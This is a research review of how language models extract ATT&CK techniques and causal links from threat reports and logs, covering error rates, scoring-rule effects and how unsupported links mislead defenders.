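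Qian gives a real example in which a model gave the answer "Spearphishing Link" and the supporting sentence referred to a "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment". Qian uses it to show that a technique's official name may not appear in the text. The example also shows that choosing a sub-technique can be hard, because ATT&CK has separate entries for malicious links and malicious attachments, and this email involved both. Using the parent technique, Phishing, avoids having to choose between them.

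Tests suggest that models usually choose the same sub-technique as the annotators once they have the right parent technique. Vasan and colleagues tested three models on logs from a sandbox, an isolated system in which analysts run malware to observe it. When the researchers also required the sub-technique to match, the models' F1 fell by no more than 0.06. Meng and colleagues report a similar result for sentences and conclude that choosing the parent technique is the harder task.

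These results don't show whether the evidence justified the extra detail. A sandbox log often records the exact program that ran, which may be enough to identify the sub-technique, while a written report may mention only "a script". A model could also guess the most common sub-technique and be right most of the time. Many tests can't detect an unsupported sub-technique. Ryan and colleagues told their models to ignore sub-techniques, and Meng and colleagues converted every sub-technique to its parent before their main comparison. With either method, Domain Accounts would count as a correct answer for the file server.

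### Wrong and missing techniques in the same output

Vasan and colleagues' experiment provides the clearest figures for recent models. They ran 49 malware samples, used four of the resulting logs to refine their prompts, and tested on the other 45. Two analysts independently identified the techniques in each log, using the log itself and the sandbox vendor's automatic labels, then resolved their differences by discussion. They found 254 techniques in the 45 logs, between five and six per log.

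Each model received a whole log and had to name the techniques it demonstrated, without a list to choose from. The researchers ran each model three times and kept a technique only if it appeared in at least two runs. For comparison, they applied Sigma, a public library of detection rules. Precision and recall follow from their counts:

| System | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
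| Sigma rules | 37 | 160 | 217 | 19% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 | 59% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 | 66% | 79% |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 | 72% | 73% |

The three models have almost the same F1, between 0.71 and 0.72, but they would create different work for an analyst. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the fewest techniques but added the most wrong ones, about 3.6 per log. GLM 5.2 added about 1.6 wrong techniques per log and missed more than a quarter of those the analysts had identified. An analyst can check and delete a wrong technique, but has to go back to the source to find a missing one.

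A wrong technique counted only if it appeared in at least two of three runs, so these errors weren't one-off slips. For ten techniques, every model missed cases that the analysts had labelled and also claimed the technique in logs where the analysts hadn't, so the models didn't simply lack knowledge of those techniques. Vasan and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty deciding whether the evidence in a particular log justifies a technique.

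All three models missed Masquerading, which the analysts had found in 21 of the 45 logs. Attackers use it to make malicious files look legitimate, for example by giving them the names of ordinary programs. In a separate test on the same logs, the models tended to overlook files with ordinary-looking names and locations. If the models assess files mainly by appearance, they are likely to miss Masquerading.

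Models can miss a technique that a report describes without naming. One sentence in Ryan and colleagues' data described a campaign that probably arrived by email, with a link that downloaded a program when clicked. The annotators chose Phishing and User Execution, but DeepSeek-V2.5 found no technique. Another sentence gave only the assessment that delivery was by email. The annotators chose Phishing, but GPT-OSS 20B found no technique. The second omission is easier to defend because the sentence alone doesn't identify what was delivered. A model that read the whole report might have recognised the technique.

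Some models make mainly one type of error. In the same study, Gemma 3 12B found about 22% of the techniques, but only about 10% of its answers were right. GPT-OSS 20B never found more than 4% of the techniques, although up to 27% of its answers were right. Supplying relevant definitions improved both measures. The study's best result came when Ryan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the five most relevant ATT&CK entries with each sentence. It found 41% of the techniques, but only 27% of its answers were right.

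When a method misses a technique, it can also miss the recommended measures against it, called controls. Haque and colleagues linked each technique to its controls. For the SolarWinds campaign, the methods with the best coverage still missed 8 of the 35 controls linked to the correct techniques.

### Why two studies disagree about fabrication

Qian found that 1.2% of the sampled outputs had no support in the text. In Vasan and colleagues' experiment, 28% to 41% of the models' techniques were wrong. These figures can both be right because the studies measured different things.

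Their inputs differed most. A threat report names many groups, vulnerabilities and methods, so a model that picks the wrong one has usually still picked a name that appears in the report. A sandbox log records events, such as a program writing a file or changing a setting. It doesn't normally name ATT&CK techniques, so the model must infer each one. When the model infers the wrong technique, the log may contain nothing that resembles it.

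The sets of possible answers differed too. Qian's reference labels for techniques contained only 13 different names, all for ways of gaining initial access, such as spearphishing. Threat reports often mention these. Vasan and colleagues' models could choose anything in ATT&CK, and the analysts' labels covered 62 techniques, many of which a writer would seldom name.

Qian's 1.2% figure also combines techniques with groups and vulnerabilities. A vulnerability identifier is an exact string that a model can copy from the page, and more than 99% of the wrong ones appeared in the report. They were also numerous. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15 identifiers per report, while the reference labels never had more than two. Because the figure is a weighted average over all three types, the rate for techniques alone could be considerably higher.

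The two studies also define an error differently. Vasan and colleagues counted a technique as wrong whenever the analysts hadn't labelled it. Qian counted outputs with no textual support separately from background mentions. But a background mention is also an unsupported claim if a graph presents it as part of the attack. Together, the two categories make up 66.8% of Qian's weighted sample, which is the more relevant figure for someone checking an attack graph.

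The annotators in Qian's study were models. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68, or 0.79 without borderline cases. But two models can agree because they make the same mistake, such as treating a loosely related phrase as support for a technique. The program that first searched for supporting text was also deliberately lenient, so Qian describes the count of unsupported outputs as a lower bound. Qian plans to have human annotators check the results.

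A study of a different kind of graph also found few inventions. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, built a system that extracts relationships from threat reports and then applies fixed checks to them. On 149 reports, the checks took 1,069 actions, and only 15, or 1.4%, concerned an invented entity. In 67% of the actions, the system lowered its confidence in a relationship, usually because the passage the model cited supported it only in part. These figures count only what the checks caught, and Hakim and Song warn against reading them as a complete record of errors. Still, they fit Qian's finding that models more often misuse what is in a report than invent something absent from it.

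### How far the error rates can be trusted

These rates all depend on an answer key, and experts often disagree about what it should contain. Ryan and colleagues had two annotators label sentences, compare samples, relabel 981 sentences with low agreement, and discuss their remaining differences. Their average agreement (kappa) across techniques was 0.68, and it stayed below 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques.

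A model that scored an F1 of 54% against one expert's lists from the study by Lange and colleagues would do as well as the second expert did. Commercial products also disagree with one another. Meng and colleagues cite Virkud and colleagues, who compared three security vendors' tools that had detected the same threats. The tools agreed on no technique for 51% of the malicious items they had in common.

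Experts sometimes disagree about a technique because of a single word. Meng and colleagues give the example of an attacker who "acquired administrative credentials" from a server. One expert might choose OS Credential Dumping, assuming the attacker extracted the credentials from memory, while another might choose Unsecured Credentials, assuming they were stored in a file. The sentence allows both, so an answer key that lists only one treats a guess as correct and penalises a model for making the other.

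Answer keys also have gaps. About a fifth of the outputs in Qian's weighted sample belonged to the attack but were missing from the reference labels, so the study's main scores counted them as errors. Other keys cover only part of ATT&CK. Ryan and colleagues note that TRAM, a widely used dataset and tool from MITRE, includes only the 50 most common techniques, and its training examples are simpler than real incident reports. If a model correctly identifies a technique outside those 50, a scorer must ignore the answer or count it as wrong.

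The rules for comparing answers with the key matter just as much. For vulnerabilities, Mezzi and colleagues reported a precision of 0.67 to 0.72 without worked examples, while Qian reported 0.06 to 0.07 for newer models on reports from the same collection. Qian compared every vulnerability that a model listed with a key containing only the main ones, and attributes the gap to this difference in scoring, so the newer models probably aren't ten times worse. GPT-6.1-Sol, a more capable model that Qian tested under the same rule, also scored 0.06.

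Aliases have a smaller but still large effect. The same hacking group may appear as Winnti Group in a report and as APT41 in the answer key. When Qian's scoring program treated such names as equivalent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's precision for groups rose from 0.39 to 0.57, although its answers hadn't changed.

Studies sometimes score the systems they compare by different rules. In *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (Nguyen, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), a language model's answer counted as correct if either the technique's name or its identifier matched the key, while TRAM had to match both. The easier rule would have hidden the error in any answer that paired a correct name with the wrong identifier. Even under this rule, three versions of Llama 2 had a precision of only 0.09 to 0.24 on six short reports. Those models date from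 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Haque and colleagues combined a method's predictions from all the reports on a campaign, then compared them with the techniques that annotators had found in any of those reports. A technique that a model wrongly inferred from one report could therefore count as right because another report described it. The scores don't measure whether each claim has support in the report it came from, though combining reports is a reasonable way to study a campaign.

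Hakim and Song measured how much the rule for matching answers to the answer key can matter for systems that extract statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose the answer key contains "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon" and a system answers "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike". Beacon is a component of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks. A rule that requires identical wording rejects this answer, but one that compares meaning may accept it.

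The audit could reconstruct the published rule for only 5 of the 12 systems and benchmarks it examined. Three others named a type of comparison but gave too little detail to reconstruct the rule, and the audit found no rule for the remaining four. One person made these judgements in a single pass through the papers, so the audit may have missed rules that exist in code.

Hakim and Song then scored the same set of answers under seven rules. The F1 ranged from 0.16, when the wording had to be identical, to 0.70 under the most generous comparison of meaning. They also compared ten systems on 50 shared documents under eight rules. Of the 45 pairs, 11 changed order depending on the rule, so a team that picked the higher-scoring tool might have picked the other one under a different rule.

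Hakim and Song tested the rules against human judgement, using 378 cases in which three reviewers had decided whether an answer matched the key. No automatic rule based on wording or measured similarity agreed with the reviewers more than 71% of the time, while a language model acting as judge agreed 86% of the time. The strictest rule rejected 40% of the matches that the reviewers accepted, so it would make a system look much less accurate than the reviewers thought it was.

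The effect is probably smaller for a list of ATT&CK identifiers, because two identifiers either match or don't. It could be larger for a full attack graph, where a scorer must also compare descriptions of actions and the links between actions.

Results on one dataset often don't carry over to another. Meng and colleagues tested TTPXHunter, a program for recognising techniques in text. Its F1, averaged across techniques, was 0.88 on short ATT&CK examples like those it was trained on, but 0.31 on expert-labelled sentences from threat reports.

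Büchel and colleagues reviewed 40 published works on technique extraction and concluded that the results were largely incomparable, because researchers used different data and different versions of the techniques. They rebuilt the 16 underlying methods and tested them on the same two datasets. Language models and trained classifiers did best when the researchers limited the possible techniques in advance, but an older approach based on word-matching rules did better than both when any ATT&CK technique could appear, as in a new threat report.

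Haque and colleagues reported a best F1 of 72.5% in those tests, and Büchel and colleagues judged that no approach was reliable enough for fully automatic use. Haque and colleagues repeated the tests with the original configurations, which used Llama 3.1 8B, so the conclusion about language models is based on a small model from 2024. Vasan and colleagues' results, with precision between 59% and 72%, are better evidence about recent models, although they come from sandbox logs rather than written reports.

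## How models add causal links that the report does not state

In the graph drafted from the fictional report, the two unsupported links are on either side of OS Credential Dumping. Deleting that box and joining PowerShell directly to Valid Accounts would still leave an unsupported link. The login came two days after the script ran, and none of the five findings connects the script to the administrator's password. The intruder might have had the password before sending the email.

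A graph can contain only reported techniques and still have causal links that nobody reported. Links also leave more room for error than techniques do. Ten steps in a known order form 45 pairs, and a chain through all ten uses only 9 of them. Models link the wrong pairs for several reasons, and some of the software built around the models is designed to add links.

### Reading a sequence as a cause

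A report describes events one after another, so a model that lists the actions in it produces something that looks like a causal chain. The model can then draw an arrow from each action to the next without further evidence. In the fictional report, the attachment ran the PowerShell script, which is a causal link, but the report only places the later login after the script. If the model draws the same arrow for both, readers can't tell the causal link from the sequence.

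A tool's design can encourage models to add causal links that the report does not state. Version 4 of Attack Flow, released in July 2026, can draft a flow from a PDF, a web address or plain text. MITRE describes the draft as capturing the "likely sequence of actions described in the evidence". But an arrow in Attack Flow means that one action depends on another, so a draft can have every action in the right order and still show dependencies that the report does not support.

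The closest measurement of this problem uses logs and alerts instead of reports. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models rebuild an attack from such records. Its 69 cases came from 23 sets of records, each used in three versions with different amounts of irrelevant material. The models searched the records, grouped related entries into steps and put the steps in order. The answer key contained 849 steps.

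The models returned their links in a list named "causal_edges" and gave each link one of four labels, including "enables" and "temporal_after". The list's name implies causation, but "temporal_after" means only that one step came after another. Liu and colleagues explain that the links in the answer key also measure order, not verified causation. There are 780 of these links, which is the number needed to join each step in a case to the next one (849 steps − 69 cases = 780). Using them to train a model to recognise causes would teach it to confuse order with causation.

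*TRACE* (Vaitheeshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws "causal graphs" from threat reports, using smaller language-processing models instead of a generative LLM. The graphs link a technique to the software weaknesses behind it and to the types of system data in which defenders could detect it. For example, they link Service Stop (T1489) to three weaknesses and to data about processes starting and ending. None of these links means that one attack step enabled another, so anyone comparing tools should check what "causal" means in each.

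Models have difficulty even putting steps in the right order. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best model, GPT-5.5, got 39.6% of the steps right. For another 30.6%, it cited all the relevant evidence it had found but misplaced the step relative to at least one other. Two smaller models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout, most often failed earlier, when they found evidence but left it out.

This scoring is strict, because one misplaced step also counts against the steps it jumped over. When Liu and colleagues compared the matched steps in pairs, GPT-5.5 ordered 83% to 100% of the pairs correctly, depending on the attack's length and the amount of irrelevant material. The software around the model also affected accuracy. On 12 cases, GLM-5.2 ordered 76% of pairs correctly when it could only search the records, and 94% when it also kept a running draft and the software checked each step for evidence.

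One case suggests how assumptions about causes can change the order in which a model lists alerts. GPT-5.5 found all nine alerts in an email attack and put only one of them out of order. The answer key lists two suspicious sign-ins before a password spray, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many accounts, but GPT-5.5 put the spray first. An attacker would normally guess a password before using it, so the model may have followed that usual order instead of the recorded one. Although its order did not match the records, it may have matched the actual attack, because an alert can appear some time after the activity it concerns.

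### Filling in conditions

A model can also link steps by working out what each one needed and what it achieved. Prapty, Kundu and Iyengar (2024), in *Using Retriever Augmented Large Language Models for Attack Graph Generation*, used this method to connect known software vulnerabilities. They prompted models, including GPT-4, to chain two vulnerabilities if the precondition of one was similar to the postcondition of the other. Their example system combined software for a virtual reality headset with two small computers, and they assumed that all the parts could communicate with each other.

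Under that assumption, the links show what an attacker could do. If an analyst gave the model the same instruction with a threat report, it could produce equally reasonable links without any evidence that the attacker had followed them. "Similar" is also a loose test, because gaining high privileges on one machine resembles needing them on another, even though gaining them on one doesn't provide them on the other.

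Hou and colleagues use a more exact version of this idea. Their system has GPT-4.1 turn each step of a report into an attack unit with three parts:

attack unit = ⟨preconditions, attack behaviour, postconditions⟩

The model first writes the conditions in ordinary language, then translates them into a fixed vocabulary of 139 templates so that software can match them exactly. For example, "the victim host is vulnerable to CVE-2017-11882" becomes host.vuln_present(victim_host, CVE-2017-11882). If a unit has the preconditions p₁ to pₘ, the system writes one rule for each postcondition q:

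q ← p₁, p₂, …, pₘ

The rule means that q becomes true once all the preconditions are true. One of the study's own annotations, for a step in which malware is downloaded, gives this rule:

data.payload_downloaded(host, payload) ← access.code_exec(host, user), net.access(host, c2, HTTP)

The rule means that if the attacker can run code on a computer, and the computer can reach the attacker's server over HTTP, then the attacker can download the malware to it. An ordinary program, not a language model, does the final reasoning. It starts with the initial facts and applies every rule whose preconditions are true. It adds the results to the known facts and repeats until it reaches a chosen goal or has nothing left to add.

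A link connects two steps when a postcondition of the earlier step matches a precondition of the later one. A model wrote both conditions, and the report may contain neither.

A small change in wording can create a causal link. Suppose a report records only that malware contacted the attacker's server. Hou and colleagues' vocabulary has one template for sending a request to the server and another for establishing a command channel. If the model uses the second, every later step that needs remote control of the computer appears to be enabled by that channel, even though the server may never have replied.

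A newer model doesn't necessarily make fewer of these errors. Hou and colleagues compared several versions of their system on four reports, and also asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 to write the whole chain in one pass. They scored the conditions against an annotated answer key:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one pass | 64.4% | 37.5% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 53.8% | 49.2% | 51.3% |
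| Separate stages, no repair | 84.8% | 76.0% | 79.9% |
| Separate stages with repair | 98.8% | 90.8% | 94.5% |

GPT-5.2 found more of the right conditions than GPT-4.1, but a larger share of what it wrote was wrong. Dividing the work into stages helped far more than changing the model.

The full system did better on these four reports than on the other 16 in the study, where its average F1 was about 77%. GPT-5.5 proposed the attack steps in the answer key, and Claude Opus 4.8 and human reviewers then checked them. If models tend to add the same unstated conditions, some of those conditions may have passed the review and been counted as correct.

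### Completing and repairing the graph

Some systems try to fill gaps in a knowledge graph. According to Hou and colleagues, CTINexus does this by predicting relations between distant entities. This addresses a real problem, because a writer may name a piece of malware on the first page and its server on the tenth, and a reader may need both pages to see the connection.

But two parts of a graph may also be separate because the writer had no evidence connecting them. In the fictional report, the sentence about Mimikatz is separate from the account of the intrusion. A system designed to produce one connected graph would have to attach it somewhere, most obviously to the administrator's login. CTINexus connects entities rather than attack steps, so its predictions would become causal links only if a later stage or a reader treated them as causal.

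Hou and colleagues' system repairs causal links directly. In a diagnosis stage, GPT-5.2 looks for preconditions that are neither initial facts nor results of an earlier step. It also checks whether each condition still matches the report's evidence and whether the system has merged alternative routes into one. It records the type and severity of each problem. The repair stage then changes only the parts the diagnosis identified, and the system repeats both stages once.

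The right repair depends on the kind of condition. Some conditions, such as a software version or a network connection, exist before the attack. The system may add these to the initial facts if the report or the target's known setup supports them. Conditions that the attacker brings about, such as a downloaded file, must come from an earlier step, so the system adds them to that step's postconditions. If a state between two steps is missing, the system may add a "bridge", but only where the report supports it.

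Repair can also remove links, because the system deletes or weakens postconditions that are too strong. In the test on four reports, repair raised precision from 84.8% to 98.8%, so most of its changes brought the chains closer to the answer key.

A repair can go wrong, as it did with a report on the hacking group Deep Panda. The attackers used Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), a Windows feature for managing computers remotely, to place scripts on other machines. GPT-4.1 correctly inferred that the first machine must have been able to reach the others through WMI, but the system neither listed this connection as an initial fact nor found an earlier step that had created it.

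The diagnosis identified the gap, and the repair stage added a made-up step to fill it. In this step, the attackers gained WMI access to the other machine by being on the same subnet (a section of a network). Nothing in the chain established that the machines were on the same subnet, so the new step couldn't run either, and the program never reached its goal.

The attackers used WMI access, and the report mentions no step that set it up. Hou and colleagues therefore conclude that the system should have treated this access as an initial fact, provided the report supports this reading. They warn against adding such a fact just to reach the goal. WMI access is implied because the attack couldn't have worked as described without it, but the shared subnet is conjecture, since computers on different subnets can often reach each other.

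The invented step was discovered only because its own precondition had no source. If the repair stage had also added the shared subnet to the initial facts, the program would have completed the chain, and nothing in the result would have shown that the step was invented.

### Joining separate attacks

In 19 of the study's 20 reports, the program reached the goal that the researchers had chosen from the report, and it found 34 paths in all. It failed only on the Deep Panda report. Seventeen of the finished chains had no unsupported preconditions. These results show that the chains were consistent, but some still contained paths that the reports didn't describe.

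The clearest example is a report on the Sodinokibi ransomware, which covers several groups that used it at different times. Some entered their victims' networks through targeted phishing emails, some through Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which lets people control a computer remotely, and some through companies that manage other organisations' computers.

The system gave computers from different incidents the same name, victim_host. In a simplified example, one group obtains a login for its victim's computer, and another group needs access to a different victim's computer to install ransomware. Because both computers have the same name, the result of the first attack can satisfy the precondition of the second, and the program links the two attacks. Separate names would prevent this link.

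One resulting path combined distribution through a management company, stolen RDP credentials, and a local exploit that gave the attacker more privileges, and ended with the ransomware. The report supports each step but doesn't describe any attack that followed the whole path.

The shared name comes from a rule that a computer must keep the same name throughout an attack. Without this rule, the system would miss real links between steps. The error was applying it across different attacks. This is similar to treating background mentions as part of an attack, except that here every step did belong to some attack in the report, and the steps were only combined wrongly.

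The same thing can happen within a single campaign. A report on the Mac malware Macma describes two ways of delivering it. In one, victims received a disk image that installed a 2019 version without exploiting any vulnerability. In the other, the attackers exploited two vulnerabilities to install a 2021 version. The system merged these routes, so its chain showed the exploits leading to the 2019 version. An analyst using that chain could conclude that patching the vulnerabilities would have stopped the 2019 version too.

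Comparing these three reports shows how little a completed chain reveals about accuracy:

| Report | F1 for conditions | Goal reached | Paths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Panda | 94.2% | No | 0 |
| Sodinokibi | 79.1% | Yes | 3 |
| Macma | 51.3% | Yes | 7 |

Deep Panda's conditions were the third most accurate of the 20 reports, but its chain was the only one to fail. Macma's chain had the most paths even though its conditions were the least accurate. Macma scored low partly because strict matching counts "UserAgent_2019" and "UserAgent 2019" as different, but the merged routes are a real error.

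The test checks whether the steps in a chain fit together, but the repair stage has already changed them to fit, so passing the test is no evidence that the source described the chain. A gap in the chain doesn't prove there was a mistake, because the report's writer may have left out a condition they considered obvious.

### Suggestions based on other attacks

A person can add an unsupported link with a model's help even when the first draft is sound. Attack Flow now includes the Technique Inference Engine, the program by Turner and colleagues that suggests techniques often found alongside those already in a graph. MITRE says users can add a suggestion directly as a connected action to explore plausible next steps and fill gaps.

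The engine bases its suggestions only on co-occurrence, which does not show that one step depended on another. Suppose an analyst working on the fictional intrusion selects the PowerShell step, and the engine suggests OS Credential Dumping. If the analyst accepts, they add an arrow indicating that the credential dumping depended on the script, which repeats an unsupported link from the original draft.

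MITRE tells teams to validate the flow against the source material, correct assumptions and add missing context. This works well for a flow drafted from a report, because the reviewer can look for the passage behind each step. It works less well for the engine's suggestions. MITRE explains that a technique may be missing from a flow because an analyst left it out or because nobody has detected it yet. If nobody has detected it, the source material won't mention it, so the check can show that the step is unsupported but not whether it happened.

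During a live investigation, the team can search its own logs for the suggested technique, but someone working from another company's published report usually can't. The new release also has tags that can mark an activity as detected or still in need of review. A team could tag every suggested action as needing review until someone finds evidence for it, although the tag wouldn't show whether the arrow leading to that action is right.

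### Wrong links between correct objects

The routes described so far often involve a doubtful step or condition, but models also make mistakes when people have already supplied the correct objects. In the last of their four experiments, Vasan and colleagues gave three models written findings on four intrusions and asked them to put the findings into a STIX file. The findings listed the software, the techniques, indicators such as file hashes, and the steps of each attack.

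The findings did not include which technique each piece of software was used for or which file hash belonged to which software, so the models had to work out these links. The correct files had 38 such links in total.

| Model | Links asserted | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 34 | 14 | 4 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 73 | 38 | 35 | 0 | 52% |

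GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 found every correct link but added almost as many wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8 added fewer wrong links but missed four correct ones. Sometimes a model connected one program's hash to other programs as well, or connected a program to techniques the attackers hadn't used it for. The researchers again counted only links that appeared in at least two of three runs.

The standard software for reading STIX accepted every file as valid, and each file contained all the techniques and indicators the researchers had supplied. The models also correctly classified 19 of the 21 pieces of software as legitimate tools or malware. A team that checked only the format and the list of objects would have found almost nothing wrong.

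These links don't connect one attack step to another, so the figures aren't error rates for causal links. Models could make more errors when drawing graphs from reports, because they would also have to identify the objects. They could also make fewer, because a threat report may state how one step led to the next, whereas the researchers deliberately left these links for the models to infer. The experiment does show that a model can have all the right objects and still connect many of them wrongly.

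### Plausible paths from very little information

Models can draw a convincing attack path with almost no information about the attack. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, tested this with seven attack graphs of their own, based on well-documented types of attack such as ransomware, the theft of payment card data from shops, and intrusions into industrial control systems. The graphs had 6 to 30 nodes. Malacaria and Zhang asked ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 to rebuild the graphs without seeing the links.

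The researchers gave the models less information each time. The first version included the scenario's name and description, and the names and costs of the available defences. The second left out the costs, and the third also left out the description. The last contained only the names of the defences, such as multi-factor authentication. The same four models then scored each of the 112 graphs from 0 to 10.

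| Information given | Overall similarity to the original | Quality of the attack path |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description, defences and costs | 7.57 | 9.11 |
| Name, description and defences | 7.53 | 8.98 |
| Name and defences | 7.26 | 9.03 |
| Defences only | 6.03 | 8.54 |

The second column measures how faithful the new graph was to the original, and the third measures how realistic and coherent its path was. When the models were given only the defences, their graphs were clearly less faithful, but their paths were almost as realistic and coherent. A list of defences contains a lot of information about what attackers usually do, so a model can infer a typical attack from it, but it can't recover the details of a particular attack.

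The task was easier than it sounds, because the models always had the exact number of nodes and links. The graph of an attack through a software supplier, for example, had 14 nodes and 13 links, just enough to join all the nodes in a single line, so a model could guess the graph's shape from these numbers.

The scores also come from language models, and another experiment in the same study gives reason to be cautious about such scores. Malacaria and Zhang asked the models to rate plans for defending a network on a scale from 1 to 6. When they labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average score rose from 1.76 to 3.44. The scores for the rebuilt graphs are therefore more useful for comparing the four versions than for measuring how good any one graph was.

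Models don't always fill the gaps, however. Liu and colleagues tested models on 15 cases, with only a brief, anonymous description of each and no logs or alerts. GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned no attack steps for any of them. A small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, returned something for four cases, but none of it matched the real attack.

The instructions probably explain part of the difference. In their main prompt, Liu and colleagues told models to omit any claim that the evidence didn't support. Malacaria and Zhang required a fixed number of nodes and links, with at least one complete path from start to finish, so a model couldn't leave a gap without breaking the instructions. Asking a model for a complete attack graph from a threat report may also lead it to fill gaps, even if the person asking only wanted it to be thorough.

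### The case for inferring links

A rule against all inferred links would remove many of these errors, but it would also make the graphs much less useful, because a graph of a typical report would become a set of unconnected boxes. Writers rarely spell out the conditions that connect one step to the next, partly because their readers can supply them. If a report describes an attacker running a program on a remote machine, an analyst can safely infer that the attacker could reach that machine.

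Defenders also have to act before they know everything. MITRE describes an investigation in which the team has established how the attackers got in and that they explored the network, moved to another system, and took data out. The team can't tell from a list of these facts what made each step possible or where it could have stopped the attack, but it can test proposed links between the steps.

In the fictional intrusion, the most useful question is how the intruder got the administrator's password. If they extracted it from memory on the employee's workstation, they may have taken other passwords from the same machine, and the responders should reset those too. If they found it in a file, the responders need to find that file and check who else could read it. If they bought it, the theft may have happened long before the email arrived, in which case logs from that week won't show it. The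 report supports none of these explanations, but the team can use each one to decide where to look next.

The false Sodinokibi path doesn't describe any attack in the report, but an attacker might be able to combine its steps in future. An organisation can reasonably test its defences against the path, provided that nobody mistakes it for a record of what Sodinokibi's users did. Hou and colleagues designed their system partly for this purpose. In practice, the initial facts would come from the organisation's own network, and the program would work out which attacks could succeed there.

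For the fictional report, an analyst could keep the link from the attachment to PowerShell and the one from the login to the stolen files. The graph could show a condition, "Intruder has the administrator's password", between the script and the login. An OR operator would connect the possible sources of the password to that condition, each marked with low confidence. The responders would still have their three leads, and readers could see that nobody had confirmed any of them.

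## How unsupported claims mislead analysts and the teams they serve

The graph drafted from the fictional report includes a password theft that the report doesn't describe, where the theft connects the PowerShell script to the administrator's login. If nobody corrects this, the unsupported box and its two links will cause different problems for each person who works from the graph.

### Detection rules and threat hunts

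A detection engineer might respond to the graph by writing a rule that alerts when a program reads passwords from memory. The rule is probably worth having, because many attackers steal passwords this way. But if this intruder got the password some other way, the rule won't detect a repeat of the attack, and the engineer could have spent that time detecting the administrator's login, which the report does describe.

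The links can do more damage than the box. To reduce false alarms, an engineer may write a rule that requires several events in sequence. A rule based on this graph might raise an alert only when a program reads passwords from memory and an administrator then logs in to a server. If the intruder bought the password, the first event never happens, and the rule misses the attack it was based on.

Unsupported claims can also mislead threat hunters. Vasan and colleagues describe a process in which an organisation receives shared intelligence, checks that it is authentic, judges whether it is relevant, and then hunts for the threat in its own systems. Checking authenticity can confirm who published a graph, but not whether the underlying report supports each step. Hunters who search for an unsupported step, such as password theft, and find no trace of it may wrongly conclude that the attacker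 never reached their network. If they find traces of something else, such as an authorised security test, they may wrongly conclude that the attacker did. The search does little harm if they know the step is a guess, because they can then treat finding nothing as evidence against only that guess.

### Coverage charts and attribution

Many teams keep a chart of the ATT&CK techniques they can detect and compare it with the techniques in recent reports. Unsupported techniques can change the measured coverage even though the team's defences against the reported attack stay the same. Suppose a report supports 10 techniques, the team can detect 8 of them (80%), and a model adds 3 unsupported ones. Coverage rises to 11/13, or 85%, if the team can detect all 3, and falls to 8/13, or 62%, if it can detect none.

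Combining many reports removes only some of these errors. If a model's mistakes involve different techniques each time, they barely affect a count over hundreds of reports. But all eight language-model methods that Haque and colleagues tested wrongly predicted Exploit Public-Facing Application. A recurring mistake like this would push one technique up a team's list of priorities, and adding more reports would only make its position look more certain.

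Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, depends partly on comparing the attack's techniques with those of known groups. A match is weak evidence even when the techniques are correctly identified. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that groups lack unique fingerprints in public data.

If a report tentatively names APT29 and the model fills gaps in the drafted graph with details associated with that group, an analyst who compares the graph with APT29's record will find a misleadingly close match. The comparison is circular because the added details came from the model's training data about APT29, not from the report.

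Suarez-Roman and colleagues saw this kind of inference when they used OpenAI's o3 to extract data from threat reports. One report gave no motive for an attack by a group called White Rabbit, but o3 entered financial gain. White Rabbit has close links to another group, FIN8, and a reputation for attacking for money. The answer may well be right, but an analyst who later used it as evidence of White Rabbit's motives would be counting the group's reputation twice.

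### Incident scoping

Incident responders have to work out which machines, accounts and dates an intrusion involves. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) explains that analysts compare alerts with threat intelligence and other information to decide which alerts need urgent attention. Responders who trusted the draft would give priority to signs of password theft on the employee's workstation.

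The draft also appears to explain how the intruder got the password, so the responders may stop looking for the real source and leave it in place.

A false claim can also make the response too broad. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model's mistake could lead a team to block a legitimate partner's domain or isolate a critical server. An analyst instead feared that a mishandled incident would leave attackers active in the network. Both described risks they foresaw, not incidents that had happened.

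### Attack simulations

Some teams replay reported attacks against test systems to see how well their defences work. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole process. A language model first lists the attacker's goals from a report. It then receives a description of the test network and writes a playbook with a command and a technique identifier for each step, and links showing which steps depend on others. Caldera, MITRE's open-source tool for simulating attacks, runs the commands. When a command fails, the model receives the error message and rewrites the command, up to three times.

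The researchers tested four models on 11 reports from the Korea Internet & Security Agency. These reports are unusually easy to convert, because the agency organises them by ATT&CK tactic and technique and includes details such as commands and file paths. The researchers also tried 10 reports from the dataset of an earlier system, AURORA, whose reports are much shorter on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest F1 on the Korean reports, produced these results:

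| Measure | 11 Korean reports | 10 AURORA reports |
|---|---|---|
| Valid technique identifiers | 94.91% | Not given |
| Precision | 73.95% | 27.31% |
| Recall | 52.48% | 34.71% |
| Steps that ran at first | 69.63% | 32.90% |
| Steps that ran after rewriting | 84.22% | 65.17% |

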